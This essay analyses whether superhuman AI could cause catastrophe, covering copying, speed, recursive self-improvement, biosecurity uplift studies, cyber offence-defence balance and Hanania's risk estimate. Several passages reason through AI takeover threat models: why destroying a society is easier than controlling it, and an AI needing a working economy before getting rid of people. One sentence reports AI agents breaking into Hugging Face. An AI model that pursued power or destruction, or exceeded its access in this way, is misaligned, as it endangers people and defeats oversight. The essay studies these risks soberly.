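Suppose that the quality of an attempt depends partly on something all the copies share, such as how well their training suits the problem, and partly on chance that differs between attempts. If ρ (rho) is the share of the variance that the copies have in common, and both parts follow a bell curve, then

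expected best of N copies = √(1 − ρ) × expected best of N independent attempts

The table gives the expected best attempt, in standard deviations above the AI's own average attempt.

| Number of attempts | Independent | Half the variance shared | 90% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.54 |

If copies of an AI share half the variance in the quality of their attempts, the best of a million copies is only about as good as the best of 2,000 independent attempts. For a hard proof that requires an attempt 5 standard deviations above the AI's average, a million independent attempts have about a 25 percent chance of success, while a million such copies have less than a 2 percent chance.

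One half is only an illustration, and the true share surely differs between tasks. Developers can lower it by giving the copies different information, instructions or training. But *Lossy self-improvement*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts more loss and repetition as developers put more agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on the same problem.

Correlation matters much less when the copies work on different problems. Suppose an AI can solve one in ten open problems of some kind. If a thousand half-correlated copies all attempt the same problem, they have about a 91 percent chance of solving it. If each copy takes a different problem, they can expect to solve about a hundred. The real von Neumann had to divide his time between mathematics, nuclear weapons, computing and weather prediction. Each of his copies could work on just one subject, and some could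 work in small fields that have never had anyone of his ability.

Copying would also spread any faults to every field. A thousand copies of von Neumann advising a thousand officials on nuclear strategy might all have recommended preventive war, and the officials might have mistaken the copies' agreement for strong evidence.

A genius may also suit only some of the problems in a field, as a physicist argues in 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years* (2022). Einstein made extraordinary progress while his background and interests matched the open questions, then spent decades on a unified theory without any useful result. According to 4gravitons, a century of Einstein's thinking wouldn't have found the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles, but a century of work by many different physicists did. This judgement rests on one life, but it suggests that a thousand different geniuses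 would be worth more than a thousand copies of one. 4gravitons accepts that an AI simulating a population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over the years, could keep making progress.

### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, and developers could train some of them for particular jobs. In biology and medicine, he expected them to achieve in five to ten years what would otherwise take people fifty to a hundred.

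A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of a genius's thinking every year. Amodei predicts only a tenfold acceleration from this, so his forecast is compatible with steeply diminishing returns, even though the change he predicts is enormous.

His company, Anthropic, already runs many AI workers, though they are much less capable than the ones he imagined. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Hyperdimensional's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will reach the hundreds of thousands.

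Smith, on Noahpinion, gives three reasons why AI could greatly raise productivity even if individual intelligence has almost reached its limit. The first is that AI can be replicated. A society can't quickly produce more human minds, and birth rates are falling, but it can build more data centres by reinvesting part of its output. Smith compares this to finding a way to manufacture land in any city. Robots would extend this to physical work, and each person could eventually direct many machines. He expects something like another industrial revolution, not infinite output.

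This argument is convincing for tasks where the copies' contributions add up. Machine arithmetic is a precedent, because it changed the world through the number of calculations it made possible. The argument is less convincing where the copies must share something scarce, such as a laboratory or a customer's attention.

Smith's second reason is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it down. The German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does it, because each employee uses different small tricks, sometimes without noticing. If workers wore cameras and sensors, an AI could combine what thousands of them do, suggest improvements and learn from the results. This could help lagging factories catch up faster and the best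 ones improve faster.

An AI would need to handle huge amounts of data for this, but it wouldn't need to be cleverer than an engineer. The factory would still have to try each suggestion, and many would fail. Smith presents the idea as a possibility and gives no example of a factory where it has worked.

His third reason is cloud laws, regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp. Finding them would also depend more on memory and data handling than on cleverness. If Smith is right about even one of the three, Chollet's claim that human intelligence is close to its limit could be correct and still be a poor guide to how far AI will change the economy.

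### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In his blog exchange with Pinker, Aaronson argued that superintelligence is a coherent idea, whether or not anyone can build it. He imagined an AI that says whatever Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times as fast. If it started with the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added thousands of equally fast copies each of von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, and suggested that people would have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out the results.

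One of Pinker's two objections about speed is that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster is "a rounding error". Scientists make progress by looking in the right places, and he thinks that depends on the quality of the mind.

Pinker is right about blind search, where a thousandfold speed-up would add only about ten yes-or-no choices to the theories an AI could handle, just as it added about ten cities to a delivery route. But Einstein didn't search blindly, and Aaronson replied that the AI in his example has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed. A problem that would have taken Einstein twenty years would take this AI about a week. Pinker's objection still applies to problems that would have taken Einstein a billion years, since the AI would need a million. The value of speed therefore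 depends on how many important problems are only slightly too hard for a brilliant person to solve in a lifetime, and nobody knows that number.

Speeding up a mind also doesn't give it talent it lacks. Davis imagined speeding up his mediocre scientist of 1910 a thousandfold and expected thousands of mediocre papers. He agreed that a faster Einstein might have produced the famous papers within days, but doubted that anyone could say how much more he would have produced afterwards. Aaronson thinks it would be radical to assume that Einstein would have added little in a thousand years at his peak. Einstein's unproductive decades make that assumption less radical than Aaronson suggests, but an AI that got stuck could, unlike Einstein, set a hundred copies of itself to work on other questions.

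Pinker's second objection is that science depends on particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which don't produce data any sooner when scientists think faster. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," he writes. He is right, and Aaronson had already conceded that his AI would wait an excruciatingly long time for results. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a one-day experiment would seem to take almost three years.

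How much the waiting matters depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes half of a project's time, doing it a thousand times as fast makes the project about twice as fast. If it takes 90 percent, the project becomes about 10 times as fast, and if it takes 99 percent, about 91 times. Thinking makes up a larger share of the work in theoretical physics than in drug development.

A fast thinker can also get more out of data that already exist. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, argued that physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862, so a thinker like the one Aaronson describes could have found it 43 years before Einstein. Like Amodei's CRISPR example, this relies on hindsight, but it suggests that important results can be discoverable for decades before anyone has the necessary idea.

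Speed is most valuable against opponents who can't match it. In the comments that Hanania published, one reader noted that for a mind a million times as fast as ours, one second would feel like eleven days. Another thought that we would have no defence against an AI able to persuade ten thousand people at the same moment. In these cases the AI doesn't have to wait for an experiment, because it only has to act before people do. Hanania admitted that he didn't know how to think about speed, but concluded from Pinker's argument that the need for laboratories would at least give us some time. That conclusion is reasonable for an AI that has to invent a new weapon, but much less so for one that can do harm with existing software.

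### When improvement feeds on itself

An AI could also be exceptional at AI research. It might then help build a better AI, which would be better at building the next one. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months, and every doubling makes AI research twice as fast. The table shows how long each doubling takes if it requires 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times as much work as the one before.

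| Doubling | 1.5 times the work | 2 times the work | 2.5 times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 6.8 | 12 | 18.8 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 12 | 23.4 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 12 | 29.3 |

The research gets harder in every column, but progress slows down only in the last one. In the first column it accelerates, because each doubling speeds up research more than it makes the next one harder. If every doubling did this, infinitely many would fit into 48 months. That can't happen in practice, so the trend in the first column must eventually end.

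*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same balance with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. The number depends on how a company does its research and needn't pass 1 at any particular level of ability. Self-amplifying growth could therefore begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress could also be very fast without being self-amplifying.

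A technical note on the Alignment Forum gives an example of the second case, according to Marlow's blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*. In the note's model, AI takes over all AI research and the feedback strength is 0.7, below the 1 needed for runaway growth. The model still produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year, because full automation brings one very large jump in research effort. These are one author's estimates, but they show that ruling out a runaway loop doesn't rule out a large speed-up.

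### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad says that people who predict AI will rapidly improve itself to vastly superhuman levels are making an extraordinary claim and haven't provided the evidence it needs. He doesn't say this could never happen.

He points out that rapid growth often stops. In 1960 a well-known model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. He also gives specific reasons to expect AI's growth to slow. Some steps in improving an AI will be hard to speed up and will hold back the rest. Chipmakers are running into physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.

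Thorstad's most important reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents".

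He is right that greater intelligence can't replenish the supply of easy discoveries. But the number of discoveries also depends on how fast the number and skill of researchers grow. New drugs didn't create new drug researchers, whereas discoveries in AI research might produce more and better AI researchers, who could then make further discoveries. The history of drug research is evidence that discoveries get harder, as they do in every column of the table, but it doesn't show which column AI research belongs in.

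Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits has grown 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers have become 33 million times as intelligent.

This argument depends heavily on how one measures performance. Chess ratings use a scale on which every 400 rating points multiplies the expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, which doubled about every seven months from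 2019 to 2025. But developers were also increasing computing power exponentially in those years, so the trend isn't evidence that AI could keep up the pace without more computers.

Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers also applies to the exceptional-minds reply. Chalmers had pointed out that Alan Turing's advantage over an average person led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. He took this as evidence that a small increase in a designer's ability can lead to a much larger increase in the ability of what they design. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the start of a field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. The great difference that Turing or von Neumann made at one moment can't show that the next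 improvement would bring as much.

Thorstad also questions whether AI could sustain explosive growth over many orders of magnitude, which is much more than the exceptional-minds reply needs. An AI that improved itself tenfold and then stopped would fall short of a singularity, but it might still be far better than any person at something important.

### How strong was the feedback in 2026?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify the condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They measured research progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training an equally capable AI takes half as much computation.

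By their rough calculation, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so each doubling of efficiency has required about a doubling of effort. A doubling of efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to the index. To sustain an acceleration without more people or computers, those 4.5 points would have to more than double the research effort, so each point would have to add at least about 15 percent to it.

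The best available estimate is that each additional point makes engineers about 9 percent more productive. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating under its own power, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

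The conclusion is fragile. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, each point would have added only about 4 percent. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If the whole gain came from the last eight points, each of those added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate for one stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process, which lowers the threshold in their formula to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, each unit of it has achieved less, and the threshold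 is higher.

In a July note published by METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper called the calibration very loose. They wrote that a shortage of data, computing or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out, but that the evidence for any of these limits isn't overwhelming. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain about how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

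Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a more direct measure of how much AI contributes to the company's research. The index is based on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works without any human). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, 26 percent of the company's AI research and development had reached level 4 by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. None had reached level 5.

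The share of work led by AI has risen very fast, but it doesn't directly measure how fast the work gets done. AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and save little time if those tasks were the easy ones, or if people became the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the firm that He and colleagues studied. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The index also isn't based on a standard method, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

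Even if the feedback became strong enough, it might not stay strong. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own training that are easy to test and then has to wait for the other parts to improve. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Some better algorithms may also help only on larger computers, in which case AI researchers would have to wait for somebody to build them.

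AI progress could also accelerate in only a few areas. To improve AI, a system has to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think that skill might advance together with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, while messier abilities lag behind. AI would then become extraordinary at those skills very quickly without becoming much better at running a company or treating patients. Smith's economic gains would mostly come later, but software that finds flaws in other software could be among the first things to improve.

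## Whether narrow superhuman ability is enough for catastrophe

Software that finds flaws in other software helps both people who want to break into a hospital's network and people who protect it. An AI could therefore be superhuman at finding such flaws, and have very large effects, without killing most people or permanently taking control away from them. For a catastrophe to happen, the ability has to be dangerous enough, somebody or something has to use it to do harm, and defenders have to fall behind. Carlsmith's and Bostrom's lists of powerful abilities only help show which abilities might be dangerous enough.

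An obedient AI, or one that makes no plans at all, could be as dangerous as a rebellious one. One of Hanania's readers asked why a machine that could cause a catastrophe wouldn't do so at the request of dictators, terrorists or religious fanatics, who already exist. But few people want to kill most of humanity, and dictators generally want people to rule. Misuse is therefore more likely to cause a limited disaster or a dictatorship than human extinction.

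### Ruling people and killing them

In his first essay, Hanania considered only whether an AI could control people. He argued that it would have to understand how they affect one another, and that societies are too complex for that. Three guests at a party form 3 pairs, and six form 15. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a country of 300 million has about 45 quadrillion.

Hanania also doubted that an AI could learn to rule the world by simulation, as programs had learned chess and Go, because a simulated society, unlike a simulated game of chess, is only a model of the real thing. To test the model, the AI would need the control over real society that it was trying to gain. If it took power gradually instead, people would have time to adjust and to build rival AIs. He concluded that a sufficiently clever machine would foresee these obstacles and settle for making its company more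 efficient.

The number of pairs shows how complicated a society is, but not how much of it an AI would have to understand. One reader compared the task to driving from Los Angeles to New York, where the driver has to keep heading northeast and avoid the nearest cars, but doesn't need to model the thousands of other drivers on the road. The same reader pointed out that a president can kill millions of people by ordering a nuclear attack, without knowing anything about them. Hanania replied that he had thought complexity theory was a useful way to approach the subject, but that this now seemed wrong.

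The driving example is less convincing than the nuclear one because other drivers also want to avoid a collision, whereas people resisting a takeover would try to make the AI fail. The nuclear example shows that mass killing requires hardly any ability to predict society, so the limits on social prediction offer little protection against it. But a president has this power only because thousands of people built the weapons and others will obey the order, and an AI would have to obtain something equivalent.

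### Why destruction takes less than control

A society works only while its food, water, power, medicine and government all work. To destroy it, someone only has to disrupt it badly enough once, without needing to predict or care what condition it ends up in, whereas controlling it means keeping it in a chosen condition for years while other people resist.

Suppose taking control requires 20 independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success. The chance that all of them succeed is only about 12 percent. Now suppose there are 20 independent ways to cause a collapse, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If all 20 are tried, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. Taking control is therefore much more likely to fail, even though each step is far more likely to succeed than each attempt to cause a collapse.

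This example exaggerates the difference, because each way of causing a collapse also has steps. If there are five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, each way works about 3 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 20 works falls to 47 percent. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because one missing skill could make them all fail and a failed attempt would warn the defenders.

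Killing everyone is harder than causing a collapse or killing most people, because every isolated community has to die. If a thousand such communities each had an independent 99 percent chance of dying, the chance that all of them died would be about one in 23,000. Extinction would be more likely than that if a disaster affected all of them in the same way.

Another of Hanania's readers noted that an AI would also depend on servers and a power supply, which humans or robots would have to maintain. An AI with long-term goals, such as Bostrom's paperclip machine, would therefore have to control a working industrial economy before it could safely get rid of people. Destruction without that control mainly suits attackers who don't need anything afterwards, such as a terrorist group or an AI indifferent to its own survival.

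Destructive power can also bring some control through threats, but history suggests that this control is limited. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

### Practical skill as a bottleneck

After Hanania gave up the argument from social complexity, he relied more on physical obstacles, since even a very intelligent attacker may need laboratories and people with practical skills. The best public evidence on how far AI removes these obstacles comes from biology.

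*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity. A random 77 of them could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet.

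Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small (p = 0.759). In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success somewhat less likely, but it probably didn't triple the chance of success. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

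So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The participants' experience suggests that practical skill was part of the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone. People who used AI more intensively didn't do noticeably better on the one task where the researchers could check. But bad advice was also an obstacle, since the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed analysis. Better models could remove that obstacle without anyone gaining manual skill. Experts had expected another task to be difficult because it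 depends on hands-on experience, but it turned out to be much easier than they expected, even without AI. It is therefore hard to predict which practical skills will hold an attacker back.

Novices did far better with AI when the work took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave biology novices difficult questions and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models were from roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so better AI can't explain much of the difference. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but together they suggest that much of what AI adds to a novice's knowledge doesn't carry over to laboratory work.

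Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested models from mid-2025, and later models, better training in how to use them, or automated equipment could make a novice more successful. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to set up, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents.

The trial also doesn't test the exceptional-minds reply directly, because it measured how much AI helped people who lacked basic skills. A trained biologist already has those skills and might benefit more from a superhuman idea. But there are fewer trained biologists than novices, and very few people in either group want to cause a catastrophe.

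The evidence from 2026 suggests that physical bottlenecks limit computer attacks much less. But to kill most people, such an attack would have to cause lasting physical damage, and operators can often repair equipment or run it by hand.

### When defenders have the same AI

An AI that helps attackers can usually help defenders too. Who benefits more depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers over defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term has several meanings, including how difficult an attack is and how much damage it does. It recommends asking how AI shifts the balance rather than which side it favours overall.

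Attackers often have an easier task than defenders. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than building a comprehensive defence. But defenders can start first, and once they fix a weakness, no attacker can exploit it.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. Attackers find some share of them, and defenders fix some share before the attackers can use them. The table gives the chance that attackers find at least one unfixed flaw, assuming the two sides' successes are independent.

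| Share attackers find | Share defenders fix in time | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 63% |
| 50% | 90% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 99% | 39% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 9.5% |

If only attackers have AI, as in the second row, a break-in is almost certain. If defenders also have AI and fix nearly every flaw, they can end up safer than before, even against attackers who find every flaw. In the last row, defenders leave only one flaw in a thousand unfixed. Reaching that level takes more than intelligence, because users have to install the fixes.

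The same AI can therefore speed up attackers more than defenders if thinking makes up a larger share of the work in an attack than in a defence. This may be true in biology, despite the practical obstacles that novices face. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that cures would lag behind new threats because they take a long time to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but also lists many open questions. Defenders could do much of the slow work before a particular threat appears, for example by setting up disease monitoring and improving ventilation.

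Defence may be even harder when an attack works through society. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that many kinds of AI misuse are harder and more expensive to defend against than software flaws, because they interfere with complex social systems that are slow to change. Nobody can change how millions of people decide whom to trust by distributing a patch, as a company can to fix a program.

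A ceiling on AI performance could even help attackers. While AI keeps improving, defenders with the best systems may be able to stay ahead of attackers with cheaper or older ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that this lead may disappear near a performance ceiling, so the outcome could then depend on whether the ability itself favours attack or defence. If Chollet is right that intelligence has a ceiling not far above human level, that is reassuring only for abilities with which an attacker at the ceiling still couldn't do catastrophic harm.

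### Humanity and its tools

The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned whether a superhuman AI could overpower humanity. (An x-risk, or existential risk, threatens humanity's survival or long-term future.) Her main objection is that people who argue it could are comparing the AI with one person, when they should compare it with a society.

A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation, not from being cleverer. Grace also notes that even with von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs. She writes that expecting a machine slightly smarter than a person to match such a project is wrong by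 a factor of about a hundred thousand.

This is a strong objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman mind could quickly build new weapons by itself. It is much weaker against many copies of that mind, and Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. In a footnote, she also acknowledges best-shot tasks, where a group does only as well as its best member. If the hardest mathematical problem any person can solve is at level 9, all of humanity together can't solve one at level 10, so an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could surpass everyone by solving it. The exceptional-minds reply depends on cases like this. But solving the level-10 problem could lead to catastrophe only if the solution were dangerous without a project the size of the Manhattan Project behind it.

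Grace also argues that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. An AI that makes art would far outpace a human artist of 2015, but perhaps not one of late 2022 who uses an AI art program. The same may be true of dangerous skills, since a bank's security team can also use software that finds flaws. But Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a person with an AI tool isn't automatically as capable as the AI. Experts may add more than novices do.

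Grace also objects that intelligence is only one source of power. AI systems may have no property, legal rights or positions of trust, and their owners may keep the money they earn. She thinks employers would hesitate to rely on systems whose goals they can't verify. These obstacles would matter a great deal to an AI trying to gain power through ordinary business or politics, but they matter less for sabotage. A hacker doesn't need the victim's trust or permission, and OpenAI's agents had neither when they broke into Hugging Face.

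Grace thinks the outcome probably depends on the total amount of thinking AI systems do, and how much of it they direct at taking power. AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. To judge whether AI could take control, it is better to ask about these amounts than whether AI is "superhuman". Whether AI could cause destruction may depend less on the total than on whether any of its abilities makes possible an attack that defenders haven't guarded against.

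She also thinks the usual argument proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations. Their goals differ from humanity's and they can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to wipe us out. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders and who would die in the same catastrophe, and a corporation can't double its staff by copying them. The comparison therefore shows that powerful organisations with imperfect goals needn't be fatal, but it is weaker evidence about organisations that no longer need people.

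Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that many of Grace's objections disappear if one changes the argument slightly. They argue that even if the first AI to surpass people can't overpower humanity, companies will keep building more capable ones, and eventually one of them could. This answers the objection that one superhuman mind isn't much compared with a society. But society will change in the meantime. A modern soldier could defeat a band of medieval ones, yet no soldier can conquer the world alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. Similarly, an AI able to overpower humanity as it was in 2022 might fail against a later society with better defences and other AIs on its side, as long as those AIs don't join the attack.

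Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she saw no way to become confident that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely.

### Eight ways for the risk case to fail

Hanania tried to quantify such doubts. He listed eight views, any one of which, if true, would mean that the people who fear a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) are wrong. He gave each view a probability, which he said he had just made up.

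| View | Probability |
|---|---|
| Returns to intelligence diminish massively | 25% |
| Aligning AI with human values turns out to be fairly easy | 30% |
| AI won't seek power unless somebody programs it to | 25% |
| AI will simply be benevolent | 10% |
| AI will find it useful to negotiate with us and keep us around | 10% |
| AIs will keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research will stagnate indefinitely | 35% |
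| Intelligence is really a set of separate abilities | 35% |

If the views are independent, the chance that all eight are false is

0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.12

So there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is true. Hanania then assumed a 40 percent chance that nothing could stop the catastrophe even in theory, and a 40 percent chance that politics would prevent any solution. That left about a 4 percent chance (0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6) of a threat that people could do something about, which he thought was high enough for some people to work on it.

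The calculation shows that several objections can add up to a strong case even if each is doubtful, but "massive diminishing returns" contributes little to the total. Without it, the chance that all the other objections are false is 16 percent, so including it lowers the risk by only 4 percentage points.

The assumption of independence matters much more. If the less likely views were true only when the most likely one was also true, the chance that at least one held would be 35 percent, and the risk would be 65 percent. The views' probabilities add up to 180 percent, so if the views overlapped as little as possible, at least one would be certain to hold and the risk would be zero. The eight probabilities are therefore compatible with any risk from 0 to 65 percent.

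Hanania acknowledges that AI not seeking power by default may be just one way for alignment to be easy, and that diminishing returns is close to the idea of separate abilities. Counting each of these pairs as a single view, with the higher of its two probabilities, raises the estimated risk from 12 to 22 percent. He answers that one could also split the views more finely, and the longer list would make the risk look smaller. But splitting a view doesn't make it more likely. If alignment has a 30 percent chance of being easy, listing five ways it might be easy doesn't change that chance, unless the list includes possibilities he had overlooked.

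The calculation also assumes that each view, if true, would remove the risk completely, but two of them wouldn't. Even if intelligence is a set of separate abilities, an AI could be superhuman at a dangerous one. Even if returns to intelligence diminish massively, an AI could still be dangerous because it is fast, because it has many copies, or because destruction requires so little. Leaving out these two views raises the risk in his calculation from 12 to 25 percent. The 35 percent figure for stagnation also looks too high after the progress of 2025 and 2026. Lowering it to 5 percent, with the rest of the original list unchanged, raises the risk from 12 to 18 percent.

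Hanania estimated the risk from AI with bad goals of its own, so the risk from deliberate misuse comes on top of his estimate. Easy alignment might even make misuse easier, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to cause harm.

One commenter objected that the same method can also support the opposite conclusion. If we list ten independent ways AI could kill everyone and give each a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 89 percent. That makes the case for catastrophe look as strong as the case against it did before.

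The two calculations aren't equally sound, however. Each of Hanania's views is supposed to block every route to catastrophe at once. The probability of any particular route must therefore already allow for the chance that one of those views is true. If there is an 88 percent chance that something blocks all the routes, no route can have a 20 percent chance of succeeding. A consistent calculation multiplies the two parts:

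risk = chance that nothing blocks every route × chance that at least one route then succeeds

Hanania estimated only the first part and implicitly set the second to 1. If the second part were one half, his 12 percent estimate would fall to 6 percent. The second part depends on physical obstacles, what attackers want and how well defenders prepare, and none of his eight numbers measures these.
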